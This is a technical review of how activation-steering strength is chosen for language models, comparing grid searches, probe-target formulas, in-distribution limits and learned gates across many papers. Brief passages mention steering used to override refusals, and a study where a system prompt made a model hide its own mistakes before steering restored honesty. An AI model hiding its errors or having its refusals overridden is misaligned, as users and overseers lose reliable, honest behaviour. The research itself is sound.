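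Even with better units, the search is still necessary because the best value also depends on the task. When the same method steered towards helpfulness, moderate strengths helped Llama, but Mistral and Qwen got worse as strength increased.

### Damage that the scores miss

A sweep can identify a good strength only if it measures quality well. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters as the models summarised chats, news stories and scientific papers. They used vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, at strengths from −5 to 5. Quality fell substantially in every model at strengths above 2 or below −2, though it fell less in larger models.

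As steering strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the steering, then began repeating words associated with the steering direction. When steered towards positive sentiment, for example, they sometimes added happy events that weren't in the source. Invented facts can be fluent, so someone who limits only perplexity or repetition may choose a strength that already makes the summaries false. Detecting these inventions requires checking the summary against its source.

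The safe range also differed between vectors. In Llama 3 8B, similarity to the reference summaries stayed stable for the sentiment vector at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, but dropped substantially for the toxicity vector above 1. Toxic language appeared only at strengths of about 2 or more, and the output there was often a loop of toxic words. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training. A search based only on the toxicity score would have chosen one of these strengths despite the repetition.

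Automatic scorers can also give meaningless results on broken text. In Llama 3.2 3B, two readability scorers gave conflicting difficulty scores for the summaries once the strength exceeded 2. In the 1-billion-parameter model, a strength of 1 towards simple language lowered the average difficulty from 6.00 to 4.94, but a strength of 2 brought it back up to 5.40 and doubled the spread between summaries. This was probably because some of the text was no longer readable at any level, rather than because stronger steering produced harder text.

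AI judges can score a concept's presence too high or too low. The judge that Taimeskhanov and colleagues used counted related words even in sentences that made no sense, which favours strengths that are too high. Jørgensen and Hansen found that their judge gave a concept score of zero to some responses that were clearly about the concept. They also asked a small group of Danish students to rate responses. The students gave somewhat higher scores than the judge, but the trial didn't clearly show that the judge favoured any particular method. Reading a few dozen outputs from around the chosen strength is a quick way to catch both kinds of error.

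Ability tests also miss damage. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, contrastive activation addition raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative from 43.0% to 61.0%. MMLU accuracy fell from 61.6% to 59.8%, so the chosen strength would have met a two-point limit on lost accuracy. But accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems fell from 48.7% to 15.8%. As in the experiments by Izawa and colleagues, MMLU's short answers showed little of the damage to longer ones. A quality test should therefore include the longest and most demanding work the steered model will do.

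### Testing on the tuning data and tuning unequally

Picking the best of many noisy results makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose 14 strengths each give a passable response 25% of the time, and someone tries each on five prompts. If the results are independent, the winning strength will succeed on about 60% of its five prompts on average, but its success rate on new prompts will still be 25%. Testing each strength on more prompts reduces the exaggeration, and retesting the winner on a separate set of prompts removes it.

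*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* tested the older methods over the ranges listed above and at a strength of 1, and reported the best result for each model and task. It chose its own method's strength for each model after a sweep from 0.1 to 1.0. It describes no separate TruthfulQA questions for choosing strengths, so the TruthfulQA scores for both the older methods and its own are probably somewhat too high.

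Uneven tuning is a bigger concern because it can change which method wins. The narrow ranges were set for ODESteer, and contrastive activation addition often kept improving towards the top of them, so a wider search might have found it a better strength. On Qwen2.5 7B, the new method beat ODESteer on TruthfulQA by 69.7% to 69.2%, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. On Llama the gap was larger, at 68.1% to 62.5%, and a slightly better strength is less likely to close it. A fair comparison would give each method a similar number of tries, over a range wide enough that its results get worse at both ends.

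### Tuned steering compared with prompting

Asking the model for the behaviour is the obvious alternative to steering, and it doesn't require choosing a strength. Wu and colleagues had a language model write one prompt for each concept, then put that prompt before the instruction. The table shows average overall scores, out of 2, at the earlier of the two layers in each model. ReFT-r1, their own method, trains a vector to detect the concept and to produce text containing it, then adds that vector like any other steering vector.

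| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.191 |

Prompting scored highest with a single untuned attempt, while each steering method had 14 strengths to choose from. The three steering methods used the same search, yet ReFT-r1 scored about twice as high as the difference of means. For these concepts, a better vector raised scores far more than a finer search plausibly could have. Jørgensen and Hansen searched more carefully and also found that prompting did better than steering. Their better labels improved both the prompts and the steering.

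The summarisation results are more favourable to steering. In the smallest Llama model, an encouraging prompt raised average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1, while steering raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. In larger models, prompting and steering gave about equal control, but prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries. These results are largely compatible with those of *AxBench*, because Braun and colleagues scored control separately from quality and steered broad properties like sentiment, while *AxBench* combines control and quality in one score and uses many narrow concepts.

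Combining steering with prompting changes the strength required. In Gemma 3 12B, steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to shift sentiment by 0.5 in either direction, but a strength of 0.5 was enough with a matching prompt. Anyone who rewrites the prompt after tuning the strength should therefore repeat the search. At the same strength, the combination can also do more damage than steering alone, as it did in a small Qwen model steered towards a topic at strengths above 1. Braun and colleagues still found that the combination gave the best balance of control and quality, because moderate strengths were enough.

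Dang and colleagues also found that adding steering to a prompt helped, moving the models significantly closer to the target country in 22 of 24 cases. A short prompt naming the country did so in only one of 12. But they tuned the steering on dilemmas like those in the test and did not tune the prompts. The longer prompts, which they also used in the combination, appear to contain a mistake. These prompts describe a typical Dane as "Not very happy" and a typical Mexican as "Not at all happy", although most people in both countries say in the World Values Survey that they are happy. The scale was probably reversed when the survey averages were turned into words. Correct descriptions, tuned on the same 120 dilemmas as the steering, would make a stronger baseline.

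## Calculating the strength from a target or a limit

A search over α gives every input the same strength, although inputs start at different distances from the intended behaviour. The alternative is to set a condition that the steered activation must meet and solve for the strength, which gives each activation its own value without a search. Most methods of this kind find the smallest change that reaches a target, such as a chosen probe score. In-Distribution Steering instead finds the largest change that keeps an activation within its normal range.

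### The smallest change that satisfies a probe

A logistic probe computes g = w·h + b from an activation h, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. This number is the probe's logit, and the probe's probability for the concept is 1/(1 + e^(−g)). To get that probability up to p, the logit has to reach

g* = ln(p / (1 − p))

which is 0 for a probability of 0.5 and 2.20 for 0.9.

Adding a vector v to the activation raises the logit by w·v. Among vectors of a given length, the one pointing along w raises it most, by ‖w‖ times that length. The shortest change that reaches the target therefore points along w and has length

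α = (g* − g) / ‖w‖

If the logit is already at or above the target, α is zero. With ‖w‖ = 2 and a target probability of 0.9, three activations get these strengths:

| Starting logit | Starting probability | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.60 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 95% | 0 |

A fixed strength of 1.60 would also be enough for all three to reach the target, but it would push two of them past it. The same formula can be used to suppress a concept, since a low target probability gives a negative α.

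The formula also adjusts for activation length. If the activations at one layer are five times as long as those at another but otherwise alike, a probe with the same readings has weights a fifth as large. α is then five times as large, and the relative size ρ stays the same.

The steering direction can differ from the probe's direction. Along another direction s of length one, the required strength is (g* − g)/(w·s), which is twice what the probe's direction requires if s has a cosine of 0.5 with w. Another direction can still be the better choice, since Li and colleagues got better results from the difference of means than from the probe's weights.

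Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, used the probe formula to make Llama 2 7B Chat less toxic. On 1,000 highly toxic prompts, the average toxicity score fell from 0.181 to 0.123, or to 0.088 when they trained the probe only on prompts whose responses had turned out as intended. The fixed-strength method of Turner and colleagues reached 0.162, but the two methods also build their directions differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from calculating the strength. In the plain Llama 2 7B model, which has no chat training, the score fell only from 0.415 to 0.349 at best.

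To control several concepts at once, Zhang and colleagues look for the strengths with the smallest total that meet every probability target. They need a numerical solver because steering one concept also changes the other probes' outputs when the directions overlap.

### Hitting the target every time

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, combined this formula with a more careful way of training the probe. They set target probabilities of 0.9999 to add a concept and 0.0001 to remove it, and tested on four datasets covering factual claims, hate speech, sarcasm and sentiment. The steered activations reached the target in every case.

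That figure only shows that the arithmetic was correct, because the same probe was used to calculate the strength and evaluate the result. The strengths are more informative. Their median was between 3.6 and 12.4, depending on the dataset and the direction of steering, but the largest was 249. Some of this spread probably reflects longer activations in later layers. The rest would come from activations that start far from the target or from probes with small weights, and moving activations very far in those cases can easily damage the text.

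The paper warns that reaching a probe target doesn't guarantee good output. In a separate test on neutral prompts about films, an AI judge found that outputs steered with RAPTOR's vectors expressed the target sentiment more strongly than those steered with an older method's vectors, with similar text quality. The scores covered only prompts where the judge considered the outputs valid. Both methods used the same strength formula, so the test supports RAPTOR's directions more than the formula.

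A probe's probabilities also depend on the size of its weights, so a target of 0.9 may not correspond to a 90% chance that the concept is present. Doubling both w and b in the example leaves every activation on the same side of 50%, but it changes the starting logits to −2, 2 and 6 and the strengths from 1.60, 0.60 and 0 to 1.05, 0.05 and 0. When a probe can separate its training data perfectly, training keeps increasing the weights unless a penalty limits them. RAPTOR chooses the penalty that gives the best accuracy on validation data, but accuracy depends only on which side of 50% each activation falls, not on whether the probabilities are right. Before relying on a target of 0.9, it is worth checking that about 90% of the activations the probe scores at 0.9 show the concept.

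### A guarantee about activations

*LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) uses the formula to guarantee that the probe's reading after steering is within a range set by the user, such as a toxicity probability between 0 and 0.005. If an activation's reading is outside the range, the method moves the activation to the nearest point where the reading is within it. Otherwise, it leaves the activation unchanged.

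The method solves this problem separately at each layer. Solving it for all layers together would require predicting how a change at one layer affects the next, which has no simple formula. Each layer's change is the smallest possible for that layer, but the total change across layers may be larger than necessary.

The guarantee covers only the probe's readings. It would extend to the generated text only if the probe were right about every activation the model can reach, which Cheng and Amo Alonso say rarely holds. They tested toxicity, sentiment and switching from English to Spanish in three models, steering every layer after the eighth. Readings stayed in the requested range throughout, and a lower target reliably produced fewer toxic or negative texts, though some remained even at the most extreme targets. Higher probe accuracy did not mean that the output could be steered further. The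 toxicity probes were about 90% accurate and the sentiment probes about 80%, yet sentiment could be steered over a wider range.

The switch to Spanish worked almost perfectly on text like the training data. Cheng and Amo Alonso then tried the same settings on other kinds of English text. The table shows the average probability that the output was Spanish, according to a separate language classifier.

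| Prompts | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Poems | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Parliamentary proceedings | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Computer code | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

When Gemma failed, it often wrote in French or Portuguese. A probe trained only to separate English from Spanish may well classify Portuguese as Spanish, so the guarantee can hold even when the text is in the wrong language.

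### Checking the target against real errors

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, tie the target to the model's actual performance. Their method, MERA, trains a linear probe to predict the model's error on a question, defined as one minus the probability it gives to the right answer. If the predicted error w·h is above a threshold τ, the method reduces it to τ with the smallest possible change:

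h ← h − ((w·h − τ) / ‖w‖²) w

With τ = 0.4 and ‖w‖ = 0.1, a predicted error of 0.7 leads to a push of length 3, one of 0.5 to a push of length 1, and anything below 0.4 to none. (The paper's separate formula for the strength has the sign reversed. Taken literally, it leaves the high predicted errors alone and raises the low ones.)

Lowering the predicted error doesn't necessarily lower the real one, so MERA calibrates τ on labelled questions that the probe hasn't seen:

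1. Steer with each of ten values of τ and measure the change in accuracy.
2. Discard every value whose gain is below a safety margin.
3. Use the value with the largest gain, or don't steer at all if none is left.

The margin is √(ln(2K/δ) / (2N)), where K is the number of values tried, N is the number of questions and δ is the accepted risk of mistaking chance for a real gain. With ten values, 500 questions and a risk of 1%, the margin is 8.7 percentage points, so MERA would reject a real gain of five points.

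Even this margin looks too small for the stated risk. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality for quantities between 0 and 1, but steering can change the score on a question by −1 to 1. That range is twice as wide, so the margin must be twice as large, or about 17 points here.

Hedström and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on five classification tasks, with two ways of reading the answer. Their score is the share of errors that steering corrected or, if accuracy fell, the share of the original accuracy that was lost, written as a negative number. Going from 60% to 80% accuracy scores +0.5, and going from 60% to 45% scores −0.25. Of the 60 combinations, MERA improved 24, left 34 unchanged and made two worse by 0.01. Gains reached 0.87 for spotting spam. On two sets of MMLU questions, MERA helped in only three of 24 combinations.

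Hedström and colleagues also tested a difference-of-means vector with and without MERA's rule. Accuracy fell in 25 of the 60 combinations without the rule. With the rule, it rose in 15 and fell in none. Part of the difference may arise because MERA steered at every layer, while the plain version steered only at the one that looked best. Even so, the option not to steer clearly prevents a lot of harm, though only on the task used for calibration. They acknowledge that steering for one task could damage performance on others.

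### Steering to a target projection

The methods so far stop as soon as they reach the target. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* instead moves activations well past the probe's boundary. Let s be the probe's direction with length one, and let m be the component along s at which the probe is undecided. If h·s is below m, then

h ← h + (T − h·s)s

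and otherwise the activation stays as it is. The target T is the average component for the desired behaviour plus k standard deviations. This is like clamping a feature, except that it applies only on the wrong side of the boundary.

The rule is discontinuous at m. With m = 5 and T = 20, it raises a component of 4.9 to 20 but leaves one of 5.1 unchanged. A second method in the same paper avoids this jump by reflecting the activation across the boundary, adding 2k(m − h·s) to the component. With k = 1, a component of 4.9 becomes 5.1, so activations near the boundary barely change, while one of 1 becomes 9.

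*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares both methods against a fixed coefficient in Llama 3.3 70B. A system prompt told the model to hide its own mistakes or to be dismissive towards people in distress, and steering had to restore honesty or compassion. An AI judge scored the text from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

| | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
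|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Bad prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Fixed coefficient | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Target projection | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Reflection | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

By these scores, the fixed coefficient did about as well as the target, but at these settings it lowered scores on all three general ability tests and made the model repeat itself more in long conversations. Reflection preserved abilities best and caused the least repetition, though its effect on honesty was weaker.

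Target projection also preserved abilities, except when it steered Llama towards honesty. Scores fell in that case because activations from ordinary prompts lay around or below the honesty boundary, so the method treated neutral text as dishonest. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) criticises MERA on similar grounds, for assuming that the inputs to protect are the same as the examples of the desired behaviour. If the desired behaviour is refusing, most harmless requests look like neither a refusal nor a harmful request. The paper instead uses a trained gate with its own set of neutral examples.

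### The largest change that stays normal

To avoid over-steering, *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pushes each activation as far as possible while keeping it similar to the activations the model has when it shows the behaviour naturally.

To define "resembles", they sort prompts by whether the model shows the behaviour and record the activation at each prompt's last token. Distances are unreliable in thousands of dimensions, so they keep only the directions with the most variance, which together account for 40% of the total. Within these, they use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the centre of the target class in units of the class's spread. If the class has a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a point 2 away from the centre has a distance of 1 in the first direction and 4 in the second. They set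 the limit ε to the distance that contains 95% of the target class, and the points within it form an ellipsoid.

Rescaling the space so that the spread is 1 in every direction turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius ε. Let z be the rescaled vector from the centre to the activation, and u the rescaled steering vector. The steered activation is within the limit if

‖z + αu‖² ≤ ε²

Multiplying this out gives a quadratic condition on α:

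‖u‖²α² + 2(u·z)α + ‖z‖² − ε² ≤ 0

The largest α that satisfies it is the larger root:

α = [−u·z + √((u·z)² − ‖u‖²(‖z‖² − ε²))] / ‖u‖²

If the number under the square root is negative, the line along the steering vector misses the ball. The method then uses the α that brings the representation closest to the ball, −(u·z)/‖u‖².

For example, a class might have its centre at (4, 0), a spread of 1 in both directions, a limit of 2 and a steering vector of (1, 0).

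| Start | α | End |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 4 + √3 ≈ 5.73 | (5.73, 1), at the far edge |
| (0, 3) | 4 | (4, 3), still outside |
| (4, 0) | 2 | (6, 0), at the far edge |
| (7, 0) | −1 | (6, 0), pulled back to the edge |

From (0, 1), the smallest change that enters the region is the other root, 4 − √3 ≈ 2.27, so the largest permitted push here is about two and a half times the smallest sufficient one. The method still pushes an activation already at the centre of the target class by 2, whereas a probe target would probably leave it unchanged. An activation like (0, 3) ends up outside the limit at any strength, so the method doesn't guarantee normal activations.

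### How the two principles compared

Vogels and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using the same settings throughout. They compared their method with MERA's formula and with fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5, all with difference-of-means vectors. The scores below are averages over the six models, on the same scale as the MERA results. Perplexity was measured on the open-ended answers.

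| | Single-token answers | Open-ended answers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.38 | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| MERA's formula | 0.32 | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| Fixed strength of 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| Fixed strength of 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 4.3 |

MERA's formula did well on single tokens but often produced broken text in longer answers. On one set of prompts about refusal, perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B rose to 27.5, compared with 5.4 for In-Distribution Steering. Vogels and colleagues think repeated strong steering pushed the activations out of their normal range.

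This wasn't a fair test of MERA as a whole, because it used a single threshold, calibrated on spam messages, for every task. MERA calibrates the threshold on each task and can leave the model unsteered. The result does show what can happen to a calculated strength when its target comes from a different task.

The comparison with fixed strengths is also limited because it included only two values. In Gemma 2 2B, a fixed strength of 1 matched In-Distribution Steering on refusal (0.93 against 0.92) with lower perplexity, and a fixed strength of 1.5 matched it on preferring immediate rewards (both 0.22). The calculated strength has the advantage that it did well on both tasks without tuning for either. Its lead was larger in other models, but it is unknown how much of that lead would remain if more fixed strengths were tested.

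### Reading a concept and controlling it

Using a probe target means assuming that changing the probe's reading will change the model's behavior. Aamir and Bin Adil found a counterexample in their experiment on giving in to objections, where removing a readable direction from Llama 3.1 8B made no measurable difference to its behavior. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) lists other cases. Zur and colleagues found that steering failed once a model had committed to a line of reasoning, even though its activations still encoded uncertainty, and McKenzie and colleagues found circuits that counteract interventions.

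Reading a representation also seems more robust than steering it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) studied how three models represent not knowing an answer. A probe moved from one model to another kept 89% to 96% of its advantage over guessing. A steering vector moved the same way changed how often the target model declined to answer questions it would otherwise have got wrong, but only by 30% to 79% as much as the model's own vector did.

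When this assumption fails, the formula still returns a strength and the probe's reading still reaches the target, but the behaviour may not change at all. Raising the target then produces a larger push along a direction the model doesn't use, which does more damage with no benefit. The only safeguards are to measure the behaviour itself at several targets, as Cheng and Amo Alonso did, or to calibrate on real outcomes, as MERA does.

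### When normal activations do not form an ellipsoid

The Mahalanobis distance is calculated from a class's centre and spread, which works if the activations form a single cloud. Suppose the model refuses violent and medical requests differently, and the two kinds of refusal form tight clusters at (−5, 0) and (5, 0). The centre is then (0, 0), which has a distance of zero and so counts as the most typical refusal, although the model never produces an activation there.

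In-Distribution Steering also leaves 60% of the variance out of its distance measure, so a push can take an activation far from normal in the omitted directions without changing the measured distance. It estimates the normal range from the last token of each prompt but applies the limit to every token, including those in the middle of a sentence.

An activation inside the ellipsoid can still be wrong for the prompt. If steering moved every activation to the centre of the target class, each one would look typical, but the model would lose whatever distinguished one question from another. The limit is therefore a rough substitute for the validity that Xu and colleagues describe, and it applies abruptly at a boundary, whereas their validity declines gradually.

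### The number that remains

Calculating α means choosing a target probability instead of choosing α directly. For an activation with a logit of −1 and a probe with ‖w‖ = 2, the strength depends on the target probability as follows.

| Target probability | Strength |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.60 |
| 0.99 | 2.80 |
| 0.9999 | 5.11 |

All four targets are defensible, and the largest strength they give is ten times the smallest. In practice, most researchers search over the target instead of over α. MERA tries ten thresholds. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tried seven values of k at every layer and chose 24 standard deviations above the average for compassion and 36 for honesty. A target that far above the average no longer describes normal honest activations, even after accounting for the standard deviation being computed from averages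 over whole responses, which vary less than single tokens. The best value for honesty may be higher still, since 36 was the highest tried.

Searching over targets still has one advantage over searching over α, because a single target gives each activation a different strength. Vogels and colleagues come closest to avoiding the search, since they fixed ε at the 95th percentile for all models and tasks, by analogy with the 5% significance level in statistics. When they varied the percentile in Gemma 2 2B, looser limits steered slightly better.

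## Learning a strength rule that depends on the input

Solving for a target gives each activation its own intervention strength, but someone still has to choose the target. Another option is to learn the strength from examples of the desired output. Learning the strength from data doesn't require letting it vary with the input, or vice versa, though discussions often conflate the two.

| | Same strength for every input | Strength varies with the input |
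|---|---|---|
| Chosen by search or formula | Grid search over α | Solving for a probe target |
| Learned from examples | Training the vector, including its length | Training a gate or a coefficient |

### Learned but fixed

Training a steering vector adjusts its length as well as its direction. Doubling the length has the same effect as doubling α, so training also chooses a strength. The weights on the terms of the training loss then set the trade-off between effect and damage.

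SPLIT, a training method that Xu and colleagues built on their separation of preference from utility, shows how this works. Each question comes with one answer that expresses the concept and one that expresses its opposite. If L₊ and L₋ are the model's losses on these answers (their negative log-probabilities), training minimises the sum of

utility loss = λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋

preference loss = γ · max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

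The utility loss keeps both answers likely, because a competent model should be able to write either. The difference L₋ − L₊ is the preference log-odds, so the preference loss falls as the preference gets stronger and is zero once the log-odds reach θ.

Suppose L₊ is 2.0 and L₋ is 2.5, with θ = 3 and both λs equal to 1, and a longer vector would change the losses to 1.5 and 4.5. The utility loss would rise from 4.5 to 6.0, and the preference loss would fall from 2.5γ to zero. With γ = 1, the total would fall from 7.0 to 6.0, so training favours the longer vector, but with γ = 0.5 it would rise from 5.75 to 6.0, so training favours the shorter one. While L₋ − L₊ is below θ, L₋ has a weight of λ₋ − γ in the total, so making the unwanted answer less likely without changing L₊ lowers the total only if γ is larger than λ₋.

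Xu and colleagues compared SPLIT with a difference of means and with two other training objectives: ordinary fine-tuning on the desired answers and RePS, an earlier preference-based objective. Each cell below lists the result for Gemma 2 9B first, then Qwen2.5 7B.

| | Psychopathy questions | Power-seeking (0–4) | AxBench overall score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 50% / 50% | 1.87 / 2.24 | 0.495 / 0.471 |
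| Difference of means | 53% / 55% | 2.95 / 3.17 | 1.055 / 0.995 |
| Fine-tuning objective | 97% / 97% | 3.30 / 3.58 | 1.449 / 1.580 |
| RePS | 98% / 88% | 3.61 / 3.63 | 1.555 / 1.641 |
| SPLIT | 99% / 98% | 3.62 / 3.65 | 1.648 / 1.650 |

SPLIT scored highest in every column, but most of its leads over the next-best objective are tiny, and the AxBench scores come from 80 test instructions. Xu and colleagues call some of the improvements incremental. The large improvement comes from replacing a difference of means with any trained vector. Training changes both the vector's direction and its length, so the results don't show how much of that improvement comes from a better strength. Xu and colleagues also applied the trained vectors with multipliers fixed in advance, so training did not fully determine the strength.

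### An on/off condition

The simplest way to make strength depend on the input is a switch. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, wanted a model to refuse harmful requests without refusing everything else. They use two vectors, a refusal vector v and a condition vector c that goes with harmful prompts:

h ← h + f · αv

Here f is 1 if the similarity between the activation h and c is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The similarity is the cosine between h and its projection onto c, which equals the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. In practice, the method passes the projection through a squashing function before taking the cosine. With a threshold of 0.05, a prompt with similarity 0.06 is steered at full strength, and one with similarity 0.04 is not steered.

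To build the condition vector, Lee and colleagues generated 90 prompts for each of 45 categories of harm and matched each prompt with a harmless instruction. The vector is the main axis of variation in the activations after averaging them over all tokens of each prompt. A grid search picks the layer to check, the threshold, and whether the similarity should be above or below it. They chose the strength α by hand. Conditions can be combined, as in "adult content or social stereotypes", or reversed, so that a model refuses everything except legal questions.

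Lee and colleagues say that either the prompt or the generated text can meet the condition, after which the refusal vector applies to everything that follows. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which ran the official code as a baseline, reports that the condition is checked only while the model processes the prompt. If so, the strength is constant within a response. In one example, a small Qwen model declined to name two countries that use the euro when a refusal vector was applied without the condition. With the condition, it answered, but incorrectly listed the European Union as the first country.

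### Scaling the push by a probe

A graded rule avoids the jump at the threshold. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, steer selected attention heads towards truthfulness with a strength of

α(1 − p + β)

where p is a probe's estimate that the head's current activation is truthful, and β sets a minimum push. With α = 10 and β = 0.1, an activation with p = 0.2 gets a strength of 9, and one with p = 0.9 gets 2.

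In LLaMA 7B, the method raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers from 23.1% to 42.3%. Fixed-strength steering of attention heads reached 27.6% with the probe's direction and 29.9% with the difference of means. The adaptive method also changed the model's predictions on other text less than either fixed-strength version did. But Wang and colleagues also sort the training questions into clusters and give each cluster its own probes and vectors, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain comes from varying the strength.

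Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering puts a similar gate on top of any existing method. For ordinary addition, the rule of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues amounts to

h ← h + λ · g(h) · v

where λ is a global strength and g(h) is a classifier's probability that the activation belongs to unwanted content. With λ = 2, a token at 0.9 gets a push of 1.8v and one at 0.05 gets 0.1v. Each layer has its own classifier, trained on 32 examples of the unwanted content and 32 neutral ones.

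Nobody labelled which tokens made a sentence toxic, so Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained the classifiers on the average activation of each sentence and then applied them to single tokens. Generation with the gate was only 2% to 6% slower than with ungated steering.

### Training the coefficient on the model's output

Those gates come from classifiers that detect a kind of content. Nothing in their training measures whether the resulting strength produces good text. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, train the strength on the output itself:

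h ← h + (c·h + b)s

The steering direction s comes from a probe and stays fixed. At each layer, training adjusts a list of weights c and a constant b to make the model more likely to write the desired answers, while the model's own weights stay frozen. The strength, c·h + b, can be any size at any token and can be negative. If c is zero, every input gets the same strength b.

That flexibility lets the method do more than adjust the strength of a concept. Algebraically, it is a small change to the model's weights, like a minimal LoRA with half of the change fixed in advance. Hsu and colleagues found that it often worked even with a meaningless direction. In Qwen2.5 7B, a random direction reached an average accuracy of 72.4% over eleven tasks with learned coefficients and 32.0% with a fixed one. The best fixed coefficient along a proper concept direction reached 65.1%. The learned coefficients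 can evidently carry information about the task itself, so the method's success isn't purely evidence that inputs need different amounts of a concept.

### Single units and exact targets

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, adjust at most 100 individual numbers, or units, in the model's activations. They compare each unit's value on matched good and bad examples. If unit i is higher on the good example in a share r of the pairs, and that share is the majority, they update its value x to

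x ← x(1 + αr)

and if it is usually lower, they subtract instead. With r = 0.8 and α = 0.5, a value of 2 becomes 2.8 and a value of 0.1 becomes 0.14. This is close to the opposite of the truthfulness rule above, which pushes hardest where the desired quality is missing. It can also go the wrong way. If a unit averages −2 on good examples and −3 on bad ones, the rule moves −2 to −2.8, closer to the bad ones.

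In Gemma 2 9B, the method averaged 83.96% on five reasoning and mathematics tasks. Replacing the proportional change with a constant vector lowered the average by 1.91 points. Keeping the change proportional but using the same strength for every selected unit, regardless of its r, lowered it by 0.92 points. Choosing the units at random lowered it by 4.88 points, so picking the right units mattered more than either kind of adaptation.

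*PIXEL* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) learns where to steer and calculates how much. It adds the smallest push that brings an activation to a chosen concept score, using essentially the formula for matched addition. It also adjusts the direction for each input by running two versions of the prompt that differ only in whether they encourage the desired property. It chooses where to steer by trying each layer at the last prompt token and then the positions on either side. The formula measures only how far the activation is from the target angle, not how strongly the output responds, although Yu and colleagues interpret a small required push as a sign that the position is sensitive to steering.

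| | What sets the strength | Varies by | What remains to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Activation Steering | Similarity to a condition vector | Prompt | α and the threshold |
| Adaptive Activation Steering | Truthfulness probe | Token and attention head | α and β |
| Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering | Classifier for unwanted content | Token and layer | λ |
| Contextual Linear Activation Steering | Weights trained on desired answers | Token and layer | Training settings |
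| Unit-level steering | The unit's current value | Single number | α and the number of units |
| PIXEL | Angle to the target direction | Token position and layer | Target concept score |

### Tests against a tuned fixed strength

An adaptive rule should beat the best fixed strength, not just an arbitrary value of α. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared gated and ungated steering across strengths by varying λ from 0 to 10 and plotting toxicity against perplexity and MMLU accuracy. For each curve, the table gives the lowest toxicity score (in percent) reached while perplexity rose by no more than 5% and MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 3%. Arrows show the change from ungated to gated steering. The LinEAS method learns to map toxic activations onto non-toxic ones.

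| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 13.7 → 8.6 | 4.5 → 3.5 | 14.2 → 9.8 |
| Inference-time intervention | 16.5 → 11.8 | 7.0 → 3.2 | 18.8 → 13.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 → 4.0 | 6.5 → 2.3 | 15.6 → 12.8 |
| Conditional Activation Steering | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |

The gate helped in all nine comparisons. The on/off method did well on the larger Qwen model but poorly on Gemma, where it left perplexity and MMLU almost unchanged. Its switch probably stayed off for many of the toxic prompts.

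The gains were less uniform elsewhere in the network. In a test on the two smaller models, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered at four places per layer, with one strength for each version. They judged the gate clearly better in 18 of 24 cases and the results inconclusive in five. In the remaining case, both versions destroyed the text.

Hsu and colleagues tested four models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on eleven tasks. For each task, they trained the contextual coefficients on ten prompts with desired answers and chose the fixed coefficient by grid search on the same data. Each figure below is the average accuracy over the four models, with 50 test prompts per model.

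| Task | Fixed | Contextual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 58.5 | 93.8 | +35.3 |
| Step-by-step mathematics (GSM8K) | 42.0 | 76.0 | +34.0 |
| Translation into Chinese or French | 43.3 | 65.0 | +21.8 |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 58.5 | 79.5 | +21.0 |
| Overriding refusals | 62.0 | 80.3 | +18.3 |
| Short personal summaries | 55.8 | 64.8 | +9.0 |
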